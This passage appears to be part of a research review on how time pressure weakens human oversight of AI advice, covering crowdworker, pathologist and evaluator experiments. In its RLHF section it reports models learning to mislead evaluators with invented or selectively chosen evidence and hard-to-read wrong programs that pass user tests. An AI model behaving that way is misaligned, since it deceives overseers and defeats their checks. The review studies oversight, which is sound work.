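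Researchers have also let judges ask their own questions in successors to *QuALITY*. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), participants talked to an AI assistant about a story until a timer ended the conversation and submitted their answer. The instructions suggested searching the story for any passage the assistant quoted, to make sure it was real. They also warned that the assistant tended to stick to its earlier mistakes, so restarting the conversation could help. These steps take time, so the timer limited how well people could question the assistant as well as how much they could read.

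### Advice from an AI system under time pressure

Experiments on AI advice usually put all the information on the screen, so time pressure limits participants' thinking more than their access to information. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked Prolific participants to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying a set of logical rules to their symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a second-best one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The simulated AI system recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent, so a participant who always copied it would score 0.70 on average.

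In their first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without timers. People who had worked under time pressure kept up their faster pace when the timers were gone, which made the two conditions harder to compare. The second experiment therefore assigned 316 people to work either with or without timers throughout. One timer counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle, but nothing happened when it reached zero. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for people without timers and the figure after it is for people with them.

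| When the advice came | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Faulty advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | |
| Before the person answered | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| After a first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Swaroop and colleagues define overreliance as giving the same answer as the AI system when its advice is wrong or second-best. When the advice came first, time pressure raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008) but lowered the average score by only 0.03, compared with 0.15 for people without advice.

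Overreliance measures the harm from following advice but not the benefit. Unhurried people working alone scored nearly as well as the AI system (0.66 against 0.70), but hurried people scored much lower (0.51), so they had more to gain from following its advice. Time pressure also reduced how much people improved on the advice. When shown it, unhurried people scored 0.07 higher than they would have by copying it, and hurried people only 0.04 higher. An overseer's job is to provide this improvement by catching the AI system's errors, so an overseer would do worse under time pressure even if the average score hardly changed.

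Some of the agreement must also be coincidence, because people can choose the second-best medicine on their own. People under time pressure may do this more often, which would look like greater reliance on the AI.

Asking people to answer before they see the advice might protect them from overreliance, since they then have to think about the puzzle, but the experiment doesn't show that it makes time pressure less harmful. Time pressure raised overreliance by 8 points in that condition and by 18 points when people saw the advice first, and the difference has a rough 95 percent range of −7 to +27 points. People who answered first also took 14 seconds longer per puzzle than those who saw the advice first.

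### Following advice and telling good from bad

Hurried people may follow all advice more often, or they may become worse at distinguishing good advice from bad. These possibilities correspond to a change in lean and a loss of sensitivity in judgments of headlines. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs to give both good and bad advice. Haduong and Smith (2024) measured both effects in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They asked 302 Prolific workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers answered, received advice that was right exactly half the time, and could then change their answer.

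Each worker judged some reviews under each of three payment schemes. The ordinary scheme paid $0.50 for a correct answer. The second also deducted $0.80 for a wrong answer, and the third paid the $0.50 only if the correct answer came within 30 seconds. Workers took about 30 seconds on average under the ordinary scheme, so the limit shouldn't have been very tight. But with the limit they sped up to about 20 seconds, perhaps because they couldn't tell in advance how long they would need.

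Haduong and Smith recorded how often workers with a wrong first answer accepted correct advice, and how often workers with a right first answer rejected incorrect advice. If time pressure only made people more trusting, the first rate would rise and the second would fall. Among workers who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT, both rates fell significantly under the time limit. These workers seem to have become worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, although Haduong and Smith attribute the results to greater reliance on the AI system, and one worker reported simply going along with the advice in the timed part. The evidence that workers became worse at judging advice is tentative, because the broader statistical analysis found no clear effect of time pressure on the acceptance of correct advice.

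ChatGPT wrote the explanations to justify the advised label, whether it was right or wrong, yet workers who saw them were more accurate than those who didn't. The explanations for wrong labels may have been less convincing. Hurried workers would have had less chance to notice this, which could be why the time limit removed much of the benefit.

The threat of losing money, by contrast, made workers take 40 percent longer over their first answer but hardly changed their accuracy. This is weak evidence about the value of deliberation, because people do little better than chance at spotting these fake reviews (about 55 percent accuracy) and may not know what to look for however long they think.

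### Pathologists with a 10-second timer

Experts also seem to give AI advice more weight when they are in a hurry. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Participants did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an estimate from an AI system. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second timer. Participants could still answer after it expired, but the image blurred after three quarters of the time.

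The pathologists' reliance on the AI system averaged 0.49 without the timer and 0.55 with it (p = 0.005), on a scale from 0 (keeping their own estimate) to 1 (adopting the system's). The shift is small but in the same direction as the increase in overreliance among Swaroop and colleagues' crowdworkers. But because the image blurred, the timer restricted what the pathologists could see as well as how long they could think.

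Rosbach and colleagues also expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. This bias would lead pathologists to give more weight to wrong advice that resembled their own wrong estimate. To test for it, the researchers compared the distance between the advice and a pathologist's original estimate with the distance between the advice and the final estimate. The slope relating the two distances was 0.65 without the timer and 0.56 with it, and the researchers concluded that time pressure seemed to weaken the bias.

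This conclusion may only restate the first one. Suppose that a pathologist has no confirmation bias and always gives the advice a weight of w, so that

final estimate = w × advice + (1 − w) × own estimate.

The final estimate's distance from the advice is then (1 − w) times the original distance, and the slope is 1 − w. A fall in the slope from 0.65 to 0.56 would mean only that the pathologists relied more on the advice, with its weight rising from 0.35 to 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues recognise that a fixed weight could produce such a slope, and they show in another analysis that pathologists gave more weight to advice close to their own estimate. But that analysis combined the images judged with and without a timer, so it can't show whether time pressure changed the bias.

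### Evaluators of AI-written arguments and programs

The writers in the debate experiments earned money by persuading judges, and training can give an AI system a similar incentive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to spot. They gave 35 experienced readers, hired through Upwork, 3 minutes to judge a model's answer to a *QuALITY* question with the story available. Ten students with programming experience had 10 minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

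The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong output. For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on ratings of arguments about similar questions and another on general ratings of chatbot answers.

| Wrong outputs accepted | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

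The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

The evaluators' time limit was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the increase. But nobody worked without the limit, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed to the errors. Readers used their full 3 minutes in both cases and might well have caught more errors with 20 minutes. Hurried feedback also didn't cause the problem in the first row, because the people whose ratings trained that model had no time limit.

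The time limits also restrict evaluators differently in the two tasks. Three minutes is too short to read the story, so the limit in the reading task mainly restricts how much of the text evaluators can read. A program and its description are short enough to read in full, so the 10-minute limit mostly restricts how long evaluators can reason about them and how many tests they can write.

The models were small even for their time, with about 7 billion parameters, and current systems are far more capable. The percentages therefore reflect how old models affected these evaluators, and are not estimates of how often people miss errors today. The alien experiment is less dated in this respect because the researchers set the accuracy of the advice themselves.

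### From hurried crowdworkers to trained overseers

A judge with 90 seconds is a reasonable stand-in for an overseer who has too much to read, such as someone checking a few of the thousands of pages that AI systems produce in a day. Both understand what they read and could find the answer with more time. The judge is a poorer stand-in for an overseer who can read everything and still not understand it, such as a layperson with a week to check a proof in advanced mathematics. The debates between experts that Irving and Askell proposed, with a layperson as judge, come closer to that situation.

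Training and selecting judges might change the results in ways that are hard to predict from experiments with crowdworkers. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train exceptionally good judges, as earlier research had identified people unusually good at forecasting world events. They also asked whether good judges in one field would also be good in another. The judges from Upwork were a modest step towards such judges, and arguments didn't help them either. The pathologists had far more training for their task, and still moved towards the AI system's estimates under time pressure. But no experiment described here gave crowdworkers and experts the same task, so the size of the difference between them is unknown.

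Removing the time limit could help an overseer more than it helps someone solving a puzzle alone, because the overseer can use the time to search for evidence, run tests and ask further questions. But the benefit could be smaller than hoped, because extra time lets a reader absorb a long, well-constructed argument for a wrong answer as well as notice a fabricated quotation. The untimed readers who reached 93.5 percent on *QuALITY* had nobody trying to mislead them.

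A direct test would give trained reviewers and crowdworkers the same AI-written answers, some wrong, and randomly assign people in both groups to work with or without a time limit. Half of each group would see the full source and half only excerpts. The researchers would need to report acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers separately, since someone who rejects every answer catches all the errors but also rejects the correct answers. If removing the limit helped only the people with the full source, those working under the limit had mainly lacked information. If it helped people with excerpts just as much, they had also lacked time to think.
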